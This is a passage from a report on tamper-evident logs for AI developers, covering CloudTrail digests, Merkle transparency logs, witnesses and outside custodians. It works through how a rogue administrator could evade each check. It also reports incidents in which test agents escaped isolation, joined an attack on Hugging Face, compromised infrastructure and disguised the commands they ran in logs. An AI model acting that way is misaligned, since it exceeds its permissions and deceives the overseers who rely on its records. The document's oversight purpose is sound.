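Zhao and colleagues consider such hardware slow but didn't test either board. The boards' designers measured modest average slowdowns of 6.3% for HardLog and less than 4% for OmniLog. None of these papers compares all three systems on the same workload, so it is hard to tell how large Nitro's advantage would be.

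The stronger objection is practical, because a company that rents machines from Amazon can't attach a circuit board to them. A developer with its own data center could, and might gain protection from administrators who work remotely. But anyone who can walk up to the machine can unplug the board, so the developer would also have to control who enters the room and who can reconfigure the device.

### CloudTrail's signed digests

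CloudTrail's hourly digests form a widely used hash chain. They protect against a dishonest administrator more simply than erasing keys does, because the customer never has the signing key.

Besides the SHA-256 hashes of the past hour's log files, which CloudTrail computes from their uncompressed content, each digest contains the previous digest's hash and signature. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* describes how CloudTrail signs the result. It joins the digest's end time, its storage location, its hash and the signature of the previous digest, and hashes the combined string. It then signs that hash with RSA, a standard public-key method:

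S_n = Sign(H(time_n ‖ location_n ‖ H(D_n) ‖ S_{n−1}))

D_n is the digest and S_n its signature. Amazon uses a different private key in each of its data-center regions and lets customers download the public keys. In Amazon's sample data, each public key is valid for 30 days, so Amazon also replaces its keys.

An administrator who edits a log file also has to change its hash in the digest, which invalidates the digest's signature. Recomputing hashes was enough to defeat the four-entry chain, but here the administrator would also need Amazon's private key to sign the altered digest. Full rights in the customer's cloud don't give access to that key, however long the administrator has had them. The customer does have to trust Amazon with the key.

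AWS claims that the feature makes it "computationally infeasible to modify, delete or forge" log files without detection. The claim is reasonable for files that CloudTrail has already delivered and listed in a digest that still exists.

A missing digest in the middle of the chain is easy to notice because the next digest records its name. AWS's validation tool reports the missing digest and the time range it can't validate. The log files from that hour may still be in the bucket, unaltered, but the tool can no longer confirm this. The cause may be innocent, since AWS warns that a misconfigured bucket or a service disruption can delay digests, and that CloudTrail may later redeliver them out of order, which makes the chain look broken for a while. An auditor should check the trail's status for delivery errors and run the validation again before accusing anyone.

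The tool's summary can also mislead a hurried reader. In one of AWS's published examples, one of 23 digests has an invalid signature, yet the summary shows 63 of 63 log files as valid. The tool can't validate files listed only in a bad digest, so they seem to be left out of the total instead of counted as failures.

Truncation is difficult to hide while the trail is running. Nothing refers to the newest digest until the next one arrives, within about an hour. Because digests arrive on a regular schedule, it is easy to notice when a series ended hours ago.

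The end of a chain is less well protected if someone stops the trail. CloudTrail then delivers a final digest, which can cover events up to and including the stop command. If someone deletes that digest and the few before it, the remaining chain is still valid but ends too early. When the trail restarts, the first new digest has no link to the old series, so it doesn't show how many are missing. An auditor might conclude that logging stopped at 1 a.m. when it stopped at 4 a.m. Event history also records the stop command with its true time, but only for 90 days. Keeping the digests in compliance mode is a better defense.

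CloudTrail's validation command checks one region at a time, so an auditor who runs it only for the company's usual region won't check the logs of a machine that ran elsewhere. The command also works only if the files are still where CloudTrail put them. An archive at another provider therefore needs its own checking program and saved copies of Amazon's public keys. The program that copies files to the archive must save the newest digest's signature separately, because CloudTrail stores that signature in the file's metadata. Otherwise an auditor can't verify the newest digest in the archive until the next one arrives.

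## Transparency logs and independent witnesses

CloudTrail's digests protect against a dishonest administrator because Amazon has the signing key and the customer doesn't. Transparency logs address the harder case in which the log's operator has the key and may be dishonest. A transparency log is an append-only log whose operator can prove to a reader, with about a kilobyte of data, that an entry is in the log or that nobody has changed the older entries. An operator who has tampered with the log can't produce the proof.

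*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a scheme in which auditors keep an untrusted logger honest by repeatedly challenging it. Unlike Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, it doesn't depend on the logger erasing a secret. It is aimed at strong insider attacks and at loggers that may turn dishonest at an unknown time. The prototype logged more than 1,750 events per second and could answer more than 8,000 audits per second.

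Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that identify websites, brought the idea into wide use. Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper specified it in 2013 in RFC 6962, an Internet Engineering Task Force document. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, replaced RFC 6962. The new version is officially experimental. According to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency*, Google still tests logs against RFC 6962 or a newer interface before Chrome trusts them.

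### A tree over eight entries

These logs use a Merkle tree, in which each hash summarizes the two hashes below it. For example, a tree could cover eight entries from around the time of the night run, excluding heartbeats.

| Entry | Text |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 00:41, nightly backup starts |
| 2 | 00:58, nightly backup ends |
| 3 | 00:59, administrator logs in |
| 4 | 01:00, machine starts with guardrail-free model |
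| 5 | 01:04, machine reads the weights |
| 6 | 04:00, machine stops |
| 7 | 04:02, administrator logs out |
| 8 | 06:10, an engineer logs in |

The operator hashes each entry to get the leaf hashes L1 to L8. It then joins neighboring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

parent = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The first byte differs so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a log entry.

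```
                 root
              /        \
            E            F
          /   \        /   \
         A     B      C     D
        / \   / \    / \   / \
       L1 L2 L3 L4  L5 L6 L7 L8
```

Changing any entry changes the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time to produce a tree head.

Suppose an auditor has this tree head and wants to know whether entry 5, the read of the weights, is in the log. The operator sends the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes L6, D and E. The auditor then does the following:

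1. Hash entry 5 to get L5.
2. Join L5 and L6 and hash them to get C.
3. Join C and D and hash them to get F.
4. Join E and F, hash them, and compare the result with the root in the tree head.

If the two match, the log's fifth entry has exactly this text. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose the auditor saved a tree head just after 4:00, when the log had six entries. The root of that tree was the hash of E and C. To prove that the eight-entry log extends it, the operator sends C, D and E. The auditor hashes E and C, which should give the old root. The auditor then hashes C and D to get F, and hashes E and F, which should give the new root.

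If the administrator has since changed entry 4, E has changed too, and neither its old value nor its new one gives both roots. The administrator can't pass both checks without finding two inputs with the same hash.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A proof for a log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash, that is about 960 bytes. A consistency proof for a log of that size needs at most 31 hashes, according to Laurie and colleagues' formula. With a simple hash chain, an auditor who had only the latest hash would need all the entries after the one being checked, or at least their hashes.

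### Split views

Both proofs check the log against a tree head that the reader already has, but neither shows that other readers have the same one. The administrator could build two trees identical up to entry 2, with entries 3 to 7 describing the run in the security team's tree and a routine test in the auditor's. If the administrator signs both roots, each reader receives valid proofs for their own tree.

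Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log can get around their auditing methods in this way, and that readers therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

The administrator must keep showing the auditor's version to everyone who has seen it, for as long as they check the log, because no consistency proof can connect the two trees. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft on logs of the encryption keys that messaging services hand out, calls such a fork permanent and easy to detect. But detecting it requires somebody to compare the two versions. Two tree heads with the same size, different roots and valid signatures are proof of misconduct that the operator can't plausibly deny, except by claiming that somebody stole the signing key.

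Readers can exchange tree heads with each other, which is called gossip, though Laurie and colleagues left its design to later research. A-SIT, an Austrian center for information security, surveys several ways to do it, including attaching tree heads to other messages. It also lists anonymous communication, which helps because an operator who can't tell who is asking doesn't know which version to show.

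If a company's log has only two readers, the security team and the auditor, they could compare root hashes over the phone. This works only if both remember to do it, and the administrator may know that they don't.

### What a witness checks and signs

A witness does the comparison automatically. It is an independent party that checks tree heads and countersigns them. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification from a community project called C2SP, describes the exchange:

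1. The log's operator sends the witness a new tree head, the size of the last one that the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature against a key it already has, and compares the stated size with its own records.
3. It verifies the proof. If the log hasn't grown, it also checks that the root is the same as before.
4. It saves the new tree head and returns its own signature with the time.

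In an earlier example, a log had 10,000 entries at midnight and 9,600 in the morning. A witness that had signed the midnight tree head would refuse to sign the smaller morning one. To do this, it needs to store only the latest tree head of each log. It may also keep the rejected request as evidence.

The specification requires the witness to check its records and save the new tree head in one indivisible step. Otherwise, an operator could send two requests at almost the same time, and the smaller tree head might overwrite the larger one in the witness's records. The operator could then replace the entries that only the larger tree head covered.

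A witness's signature means that the signed tree head was the largest consistent one the witness had seen for that log up to the stated time. A witness's first signature proves little, because the witness has no earlier tree head to compare the new one with. The same is true of its first signature after losing its records. A company therefore has to start using witnesses before the events whose records it wants to protect.

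How often the operator asks for signatures also matters. If witnesses sign a tree head every hour on the hour, the administrator who finishes at 4:30 can still rewrite entries logged after 4:00, but not the earlier entries recording the start of the machine and the read of the weights.

Witnesses don't judge what is in the log. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log of firmware (the software built into devices), where a witness can't tell whether the firmware is legitimate. Monitors, which are programs or people that read the entries, check this.

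### How many witnesses have to be honest

Transparency.dev notes that a single witness is enough to show that a log only grows, if the reader trusts that witness. To detect split views, it recommends a fixed group of witnesses and a minimum number of signatures.

The administrator runs the log, and so decides which version each witness sees. An honest witness signs only one version, but a dishonest one may sign both. If there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures, one dishonest witness is enough for a split view. The dishonest witness and two honest ones sign the security team's version, and the dishonest witness and the other two sign the auditor's.

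| Signatures required, out of five | Witnesses that can be offline | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

If readers require k signatures from n witnesses, a split view takes 2k − n dishonest witnesses. A simple majority is therefore safe only if every witness is honest. Requiring four of five looks like a better compromise, since one witness can fail without stopping the log and the administrator would have to corrupt three.

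If enough witnesses collude, the administrator can show each reader a separate history with a full set of signatures. But the administrator can't retract tree heads that readers have saved, and anyone who compares two conflicting ones will have signed evidence against both the administrator and the witnesses.

The effect is milder if too many witnesses go offline. Old proofs remain valid, but readers get no new tree head with enough signatures, and the administrator can rewrite entries made since the last sufficiently signed tree head until the witnesses return. An administrator who can block the connection to the witnesses could cause this deliberately, so readers should treat a long outage as suspicious.

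The calculation also assumes that all readers rely on the same five witnesses. If the auditor trusts one group of witnesses and the security team trusts another, the administrator can show each group a different tree, and no witness will notice. A note in the C2SP specification describes a version of this problem. It requires that an operator be unable to separate a log's ordinary users from its monitors, either by splitting the tree or by showing the monitors an outdated version, but lists the mechanism for preventing this as still under discussion.

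Somebody who controls a reader's network can also block every honest witness and leave only a malicious one, according to *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain*, a personal blog post. The post also raises the possibility that a government could compel several witnesses to cooperate, and proposes using a public blockchain as the witness instead. C2SP's protocol partly solves the network problem because the witnesses' signatures come with the tree head, so the reader can check them offline.

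Independent witnesses are still scarce. Transparency.dev describes 15 small devices, called ArmoredWitness, that trusted custodians around the world keep running. Anybody can inspect their hardware and software, and a public log records every firmware release. But one team, Google's TrustFabric, operates the network, and Transparency.dev counts it as a single "reputational unit". The 15 devices may therefore give a company little more protection against collusion than one device would.

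TrustFabric also runs witnesses on Google's cloud. In 2026, Transparency.dev listed these as staging versions, with a production witness still in preparation. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists testing and staging witnesses from an independent network operator, which has promised to support its testing witness until December 2029. An AI developer could use witnesses from both operators, but if the developer is Google, it would need to find an operator other than TrustFabric.

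### Certificate Transparency's record

When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the site's identity. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. Certificate Transparency makes the certificate public so that the site's owner can find it and have it revoked, but it doesn't prevent the authority from issuing it.

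To avoid delaying the authority, a log first returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, the maximum merge delay. Chrome and other browsers reject certificates without such promises. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a false certificate can be in use for up to twice the merge delay, or two days if the delay is 24 hours, before anyone can see it in the log, because the log may also serve a tree head up to one merge delay old.

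Andrew Ayer, who has monitored these logs for years, counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025. Sixteen were fatal, meaning the log could not continue. His slides, *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, break them down as follows.

| Failure | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| The log never added a certificate it had promised to add | 6 |
| The log added certificates too late | 5 |
| An outage lasted several days | 5 |
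| The log signed inconsistent tree heads | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 |
| The log had an inconsistent entry | 1 |
| Somebody compromised the log's private key | 1 |

A split view would appear to outsiders as inconsistent tree heads, and outsiders have noticed such inconsistencies. In November 2020, members of a public mailing list discussed a log run by TrustAsia, a certificate authority, in the thread *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (2020), where STH stands for "signed tree head". One member, Kurt Roeckx, had been collecting the log's tree heads himself and could look up what it had signed. A member of Chrome's team confirmed the inconsistency and demanded a detailed explanation.

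In an earlier case, a log at the security company Venafi accidentally published inconsistent tree heads. In *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (2017), Steve Topletz explained that Amazon's storage service failed on 28 February 2017 and that the inconsistency arose when data was automatically restored. Venafi said that it lost no certificates.

A single wrong bit can also force a log to be retired. On 30 June 2021, Google's monitoring detected a flipped bit in a leaf hash of DigiCert's Yeti2022 log, at around its 65.6 millionth entry, and others reported the same problem. O'Brien (2021) explained in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that repairing the entry would have required finding an input that produced the damaged hash, which nobody can do in practice. Ayer (2021) nevertheless predicted in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* that websites and their users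 would not be affected.

Certificate Transparency survives such losses because each certificate normally goes to more than one log. A company with a single log has no such backup. Cloudflare, which also operates logs, warns that even a software update can be fatal to a log if it introduces an error, because an append-only log can't be rolled back. An AI developer would do well to write every entry to two separately run logs. Otherwise, an accidental bit flip could bring suspicion on an honest administrator, and an administrator who tampered with the log could claim the change was accidental.

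Ayer concludes that the checks were meant to catch malicious logs but in practice have caught honest mistakes. In his slides, he traces only one of the 23 failures to a security compromise. The record is therefore good evidence that public monitors notice inconsistencies anybody can see, but weaker evidence about deliberate split views, because a competent cheat would show the false version to one victim and the true one to every known monitor.

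### Logs of software releases

Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, writes that in newer transparency logs, unlike in Certificate Transparency, the organization that produces the entries usually also runs the log. An AI developer would do the same. Readers of these newer logs also check inclusion proofs themselves instead of accepting a promise that an entry will be included.

The checksum database for Google's Go programming language is a transparency log that records the hash of each published version of a code package. When a developer's computer downloads a package for the first time, the Go tools look up its hash in the database and verify the proof that the log contains it. They also save the latest tree head and require later ones to be consistent with it. Google runs the database, but many machines outside Google hold its tree heads, so rewriting its history unnoticed would be extremely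 difficult. A computer with no saved tree head gets less protection because it has nothing to compare the first one with.

Rekor, the log of the open-source project Sigstore, records software signatures so that developers can notice if somebody signs a release in their name. TrustFabric's first witness network followed Rekor and Go's database, among other logs, so outside parties held tree heads for both.

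Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the example closest to AI use, handles requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple publishes a hash of each software release for these servers in a transparency log, and a user's device sends a request only to a server that can prove it is running software listed in the log. Apple operates the log, but researchers can inspect it and save its tree heads.

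However, this log contains no user requests, and Apple designed the servers to keep none after answering. If the night run had taken place on such a system, the log would show which software the machine was allowed to run, but not whether anybody used the machine at 1 a.m. or what they asked.

### Private logs

An AI developer can't publish a log of its employees' questions to a model. A private log has few readers, and the administrator probably knows all of them, so a split view is easier to arrange than on a public log, where strangers collect tree heads. Witnesses are therefore more useful for a private log, and they can do their work without seeing its confidential entries, because they receive only tree heads and a few hashes.

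Publishing the tree head alone reveals little, but an inclusion proof can reveal the contents of another entry. The proof for entry 5 contains L6, the hash of entry 6. An outsider who knows the format of the entries could guess the text of entry 6, hash the guess and compare the result with L6. With 1,440 minutes in a day and, say, 50 possible models, "machine starts with model X" has 72,000 possible versions, and a laptop can try them all in well under a second.

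The standard remedy is to blind the hash by adding a long random value, r, to each entry before hashing it:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ r ‖ entry)

Guessing an entry is infeasible without r. To show an auditor an entry, the company reveals both the entry and its r. The administrator could destroy the r for an awkward entry, and then nobody could match its text to the log. But the leaf would remain in the tree, and the auditor should treat any leaf the company can't open as a missing record.

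Tree heads also include the number of entries. If a normally quiet log grows by thousands of entries at 2 a.m., anyone who sees the tree heads learns that something happened. To avoid revealing this, a company can add dummy entries so that the log grows at a steady rate.

*CLL* (2026), short for "Checkpointed Local Log", is an individual's proposal to the IETF that takes this approach. An operator keeps the log locally and can register signed checkpoints, the equivalent of tree heads, with an outside service. A typical log entry is the hash of a signed record.

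### Ledger databases

Cloud providers have built similar protection into databases. Azure SQL's ledger feature hashes each change to a protected table, combines the hashes in Merkle trees and links the results in a chain. The latest hash, which Microsoft calls a database digest, serves as the tree head. A customer can have Azure send the digests to write-once storage or to Azure confidential ledger, or can save them elsewhere.

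Like any hash, a digest helps only if it is kept outside the administrator's control, so a storage account that the administrator can close is unsuitable. Digests are tiny, so they are easy to send to an outside auditor.

Azure confidential ledger runs on several machines inside secure enclaves, areas of a processor meant to keep even Microsoft's staff from seeing or altering what happens there. The signing key stays inside too. A customer who writes an entry can get a receipt containing an inclusion proof and a signature, and can pass it to anybody. Customers therefore need to trust Microsoft's employees less, though they still have to trust the processor and the software. They also still need to keep copies of receipts outside the ledger, since a customer's administrator may be able to delete the whole ledger.

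Amazon had a comparable product, Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB), which let customers request a digest of the database's history and later check individual records against it. Amazon shut it down on 31 July 2025, and customers who wanted to keep their history had to export it before then. A company that needs evidence to last a decade should choose a log whose format and proofs outsiders can verify without the provider's help, and store the tree heads outside the product.

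### SCITT

The IETF has been working on a general standard called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). In June 2026 it published *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard. The SCITT architecture was designed with software in mind, but it works for any signed statement.

An issuer signs a statement, such as "this release passed its security test", and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and its admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. Anyone who trusts the service's key can verify the receipt without contacting the service. The admission rules must also be in the log, so an auditor can see which rules applied at the time. The issuer can submit a hash in place of sensitive material.

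If the company registered approvals for model runs this way, the backdated one would be detectable because it would enter the log late, as it would in Haber and Stornetta's chain. But statements need not enter the log in the order their issuers signed them, so a genuine approval might also be late. The company would need a rule that only registered approvals are valid.

Birkholz and colleagues allow a service whose signing key has been stolen to roll its log back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. A dishonest operator could abuse this by inventing a theft. An administrator who ran the company's own service could claim on 11 January that the key had been stolen on 31 December, then roll back the log and remove every entry from the night run. Receipts and witnessed tree heads held by others would still show that the entries had existed. The service's customers should therefore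 keep their own receipts, and an independent party should have to confirm a theft before a rollback.

The rest of the standard is unfinished. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, the specification for SCITT's programming interface was with the RFC Editor, the last stage before publication, as of 23 November 2026. A format for receipts from the framework behind Azure confidential ledger was due to go to the IETF's steering group on 17 December.

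The same page lists 39 related documents, many of them about AI agents. Their subjects include records of what an agent did, who authorized it, and which requests a model refused. This shows a good deal of interest, but anybody can submit a draft to the IETF, and most of these are individual proposals that the working group hasn't adopted.

### False and missing entries

Like write-once storage, a transparency log protects false entries as well as true ones. If the administrator's software falsely records at 1:00 that an approved test model has started, the entry still gets a place in the tree, a valid inclusion proof and five witness signatures. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about SCITT, where registration proves only that the issuer made the statement.

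Issuers can register some statements and withhold others, so readers should reject any statement without a receipt showing that it was logged. This works well for certificates, because an unlogged certificate is useless in a browser that rejects it. Apple's devices similarly refuse to send requests to servers with unlogged software.

The night run has no such reader, because the administrator wants the model's answers, which are just as useful if nobody logged the questions. A company could program its machines not to load a guardrail-free model without a receipt for the request, which would be a real improvement against most employees. But an administrator with full rights could replace that program or copy the weights to a machine without it.

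### Proofs that nobody checks

Laurie and colleagues stress that logs don't detect false certificates by themselves. Domain owners have to look for these certificates in the logs, and a false certificate can do harm even if it is logged when no monitor checks in time.

Spot checks are a poor substitute for checking every receipt when a single event matters. Suppose a company's software holds receipts for 1,000 entries and the administrator kept one of those entries out of the log. An auditor who checks 50 receipts at random has a 5% chance of finding the omission. Checking all 1,000 would take less than a megabyte of proofs, even in a log with a billion entries, so there is little reason to sample.

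Witnesses don't fill this gap, because they only respond to requests. If the administrator stops sending tree heads at midnight and resumes at 5 a.m. with a log that omits the run, every witness will sign the new tree head, since it correctly extends the old one. To catch this, someone has to expect a tree head every hour and investigate the five missing ones.

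## Copies held by outside parties

An outside custodian is a party beyond the organization's control, such as an auditor, law firm, regulator or storage company, that holds a copy or a fingerprint of the organization's log. Unlike a witness, a custodian keeps everything it receives. The organization can also pay it to watch for missing tree heads.

The administrator in the night case can't reach such a copy, so its value depends mostly on what the company sends and how often.

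### Full records, encrypted records or hashes

If the company sends full records, the custodian can show an auditor which words changed. The records also survive if the administrator closes the archive account. But the custodian can read everything, and a log of model use could include employees' private questions, plans for unreleased products and, with a model without guardrails, answers that would help someone build a weapon.

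The company can instead encrypt the records and split the decryption key among several people. Suppose the key is 7. The company picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each of three holders one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One holder alone can't, because a line through (1, 10) could cross the axis at any height. If the company uses a parabola instead of a line, three holders are needed to recover the key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key.

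If any three of five holders can recover the key, the log stays readable even if two lose their shares. But if three refuse to cooperate, nobody can open it. The custodian also can't tell whether an encrypted file contains log entries or gibberish, so an administrator could send worthless files for a year. The holders can guard against this by decrypting the log for a randomly chosen day every few months.

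Sending an outside custodian only hashes of the log requires the least data. The custodian can use a hash to prove whether a log produced later is the one that existed when the hash arrived, but can't use it to recover any part of a lost log.

| What the company sends | What the custodian can prove | What survives if the original is destroyed | What the custodian learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
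| Full records | Which entries changed, and how | Everything sent | Everything in the log |
| Encrypted records, with the key split among five holders | The same, if three holders cooperate | Everything sent, if three holders still have their shares | The size and timing of the files |
| Hashes | That the log changed, and roughly where | Only the hashes | Almost nothing, if they arrive on a fixed schedule |

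A company can send encrypted records to one custodian and their hashes to several others. Anyone who bribed the first custodian to alter its copy would also have to get the others to change their hashes, which would no longer match the altered records.

### A hash every minute or every day

Suppose the AI developer's logging software keeps a hash chain and sends its latest hash to a custodian, either every minute or every day at midnight. Until the software sends the next hash, the administrator can rewrite any entry added since the last one and recompute the chain, and the custodian will have nothing that contradicts the new version.

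| Entry | Written at | Time left to rewrite it, with a hash every minute | Time left to rewrite it, with a hash every midnight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administrator logs in | 00:59 | Up to 1 minute | 23 hours 1 minute |
| Machine starts | 01:00 | Up to 1 minute | 23 hours |
| Machine reads the weights | 01:04 | Up to 1 minute | 22 hours 56 minutes |
| Machine stops | 04:00 | Up to 1 minute | 20 hours |

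If the administrator starts altering the log at 4:30 and the custodian receives a hash every minute, only the last minute's entries can still be changed without detection. With a daily hash, the whole night's entries can be changed. The administrator could rewrite the run as a routine test before lunch, and the hash sent to the custodian at midnight would match the false version.

Both schedules catch an administrator who first edits the log on 11 January. The daily hash shows that something from 1 January has changed. The per-minute hashes also show where the changes begin. If the 1:00 hash still matches and the 1:01 hash doesn't, the first altered entry dates from the minute between them.

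Sending a 32-byte hash every minute adds up to about 17 megabytes a year, so data volume is no reason to choose the daily schedule. But CloudTrail delivers files only about every five minutes, so hashing the company's bucket more often than that gains little.

Short intervals, like erased keys, protect mainly against people who decide to cheat after an entry is recorded. An administrator who replaced the logging software in December could make it falsify each entry before hashing it.

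### What the company still controls

The custodian holds an accurate copy, but only of what the company chose to send. If the logging software doesn't cover the machine that ran the model without guardrails, the custodian still receives 1,440 valid hashes that day. The contract should list the machines and accounts that the log covers, and the custodian should be able to compare that list with the company's cloud bill.

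In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested a related problem on 1,500 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). For each query, a simulated auditor had to decide whether the developer had reported the model's real response or its response to a different input. The auditor's success depended on access to the model's internal calculations. The experiment didn't involve logs, but its result fits the intuition that an auditor who sees only what a company hands over has little to check it against.

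Confidentiality agreements often require the recipient to return or destroy the material when the contract ends. Under such a clause, an executive could have the outside copy erased by cancelling the contract. A better contract requires the custodian to keep its copy for a fixed period after termination and to notify the board as soon as anyone tries to cancel.

A custodian that depends on the company's fees may be reluctant to embarrass it. Auditors have the same problem, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends protections that would also suit custodians, including mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditor and developer. A government may also order a custodian to hand over what it has, which is almost nothing if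 it holds only hashes.

An intruder who breaches the custodian's systems can alter its copy of the log as well as read it. The company's and custodian's copies would then disagree, and nobody could tell from that alone which was false. The company should therefore sign each batch it sends, and the custodian should return a signed receipt. If the company later disowned the custodian's copy, its signature would be evidence that it had sent those records.

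### An alarm when nothing arrives

An administrator who can't alter the custodian's copy may instead stop sending hashes to it. The hashes would then end at, for example, 00:59 and resume at 04:30. The custodian's copy would show the gap, but a custodian with no duty to monitor the stream might not look at it for years.

Suppose the contract instead requires the custodian to raise the alarm after ten missed hashes. The tenth is due at 1:09, so the alarm would come almost three hours before the end of the run. If the company sent one hash a day, the custodian would have no sign of a problem until midnight, 20 hours after the machine stopped.

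The custodian's call has to reach somebody the administrator doesn't control, such as a director or the outside auditor. If the custodian phones the company's operations desk, the administrator may well answer and say the problem is due to maintenance. A second person should notify the custodian before any genuine maintenance, and the custodian should keep the notice with the hashes.

When the stream resumes at 4:30, the company can deliver the 210 overdue hashes all at once. The custodian should accept them but record when they arrived, because they protect the night's entries only against changes made after 4:30. An auditor can then investigate those three and a half hours using records that the administrator would have found harder to change.

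False alarms are the main difficulty. A connection that fails for more than ten minutes once a week would produce 52 calls a year, and after a few months the director would probably stop responding to them. A second network route would prevent many of these false alarms. The board can also test the custodian by stopping the stream without warning and measuring how long it takes for the call to come.

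### Rule 17a-4's designated third party

FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022) describes a related arrangement that applied to US broker-dealers before the SEC changed the rule. A firm that kept its required records only in electronic storage had to file an independent third party's promise to supply the records promptly when regulators asked, and to give regulators access if the firm failed to do so. According to The National Law Review, the third party needed access to the firm's storage and the ability to download from it.

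This third party had access to the firm's records and didn't need to keep its own copy. That access helps if a firm refuses to cooperate or goes out of business. It does little about an administrator who has already deleted a record, because the third party would find the same gap as the regulator. The third party's promise also took effect only when a regulator asked, so it had no duty to watch for records stopping.

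Since the 2022 amendments, a firm can have one of its own executives make the promise instead. The executive can appoint, in writing, up to three specialists to help. The SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* presents the option as added flexibility for firms. The SEC also now lets recordkeeping services that hold a firm's records, including cloud providers, give an alternative form of undertaking.

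An executive's promise gives the regulator somebody to hold responsible, which may be enough in an industry with regular examinations, but it doesn't put the log in outside custody. In the night case, the designated officer could be the administrator's boss or the person who ordered the run. An AI developer would do better to follow the older version, and to give the third party its own copy of the log and a duty to report problems without being asked.

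### METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI

Outsiders have had a few chances to examine records of AI agents' behavior. The most detailed examination followed a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

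OpenAI let three researchers into its offices, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The researchers spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigation excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's safeguards and its planned fixes. The Indian Express reported that the researchers could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices.

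The researchers couldn't query OpenAI's data systems directly, so they asked for datasets. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it added a broader, overlapping set of 1,196, which made a large difference. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, told the newspaper that the team did not understand how the agents had organized themselves until its last day there.

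OpenAI also had the right to redact anything non-public. METR states that, apart from redactions disclosed in its report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future and that this affected some judgment calls in the drafting, but it stands by its findings.

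The records had gaps. The researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent action behind each one. From this they estimated that they had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Many transcripts were missing small pieces, often because a reset of the agent's working environment had wiped them.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made the log show one command while they ran another. All the cases METR found were small experiments. It looked for larger deceptions and found none, but it can't rule them out. METR also thinks it unlikely, though possible, that agents edited the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. OpenAI says that by 19 July agents had administrator permissions on the machines that hosted the board.

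If an outside custodian had received a hash of the board's contents every minute from the start, METR could have checked the 20 July copy against hashes from before the agents gained those permissions. Full copies of the transcripts, if sent out before the resets, would have preserved the activity that the resets wiped. Neither the hashes nor the copies would have exposed the disguised commands, because those transcripts were already false when the system wrote them.

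Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure is probably better evidence of how serious the incident was. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported publication, and called the collaboration an important precedent. METR calls it an excellent one. Both views seem fair, because the researchers learned a great deal that no outsider would otherwise have known, but OpenAI decided where they could look. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists better monitoring and centralized incident response among the company's plans, but OpenAI would control both.

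### Asymmetric Security's work from public records

In September 2026, Transluce, an AI research group, found that OpenAI's agents had probed websites for weaknesses during routine data-gathering tasks, and Australia disclosed an agent's intrusion into government systems (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*). Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup with no access to OpenAI, then investigated for 48 hours using only public data.

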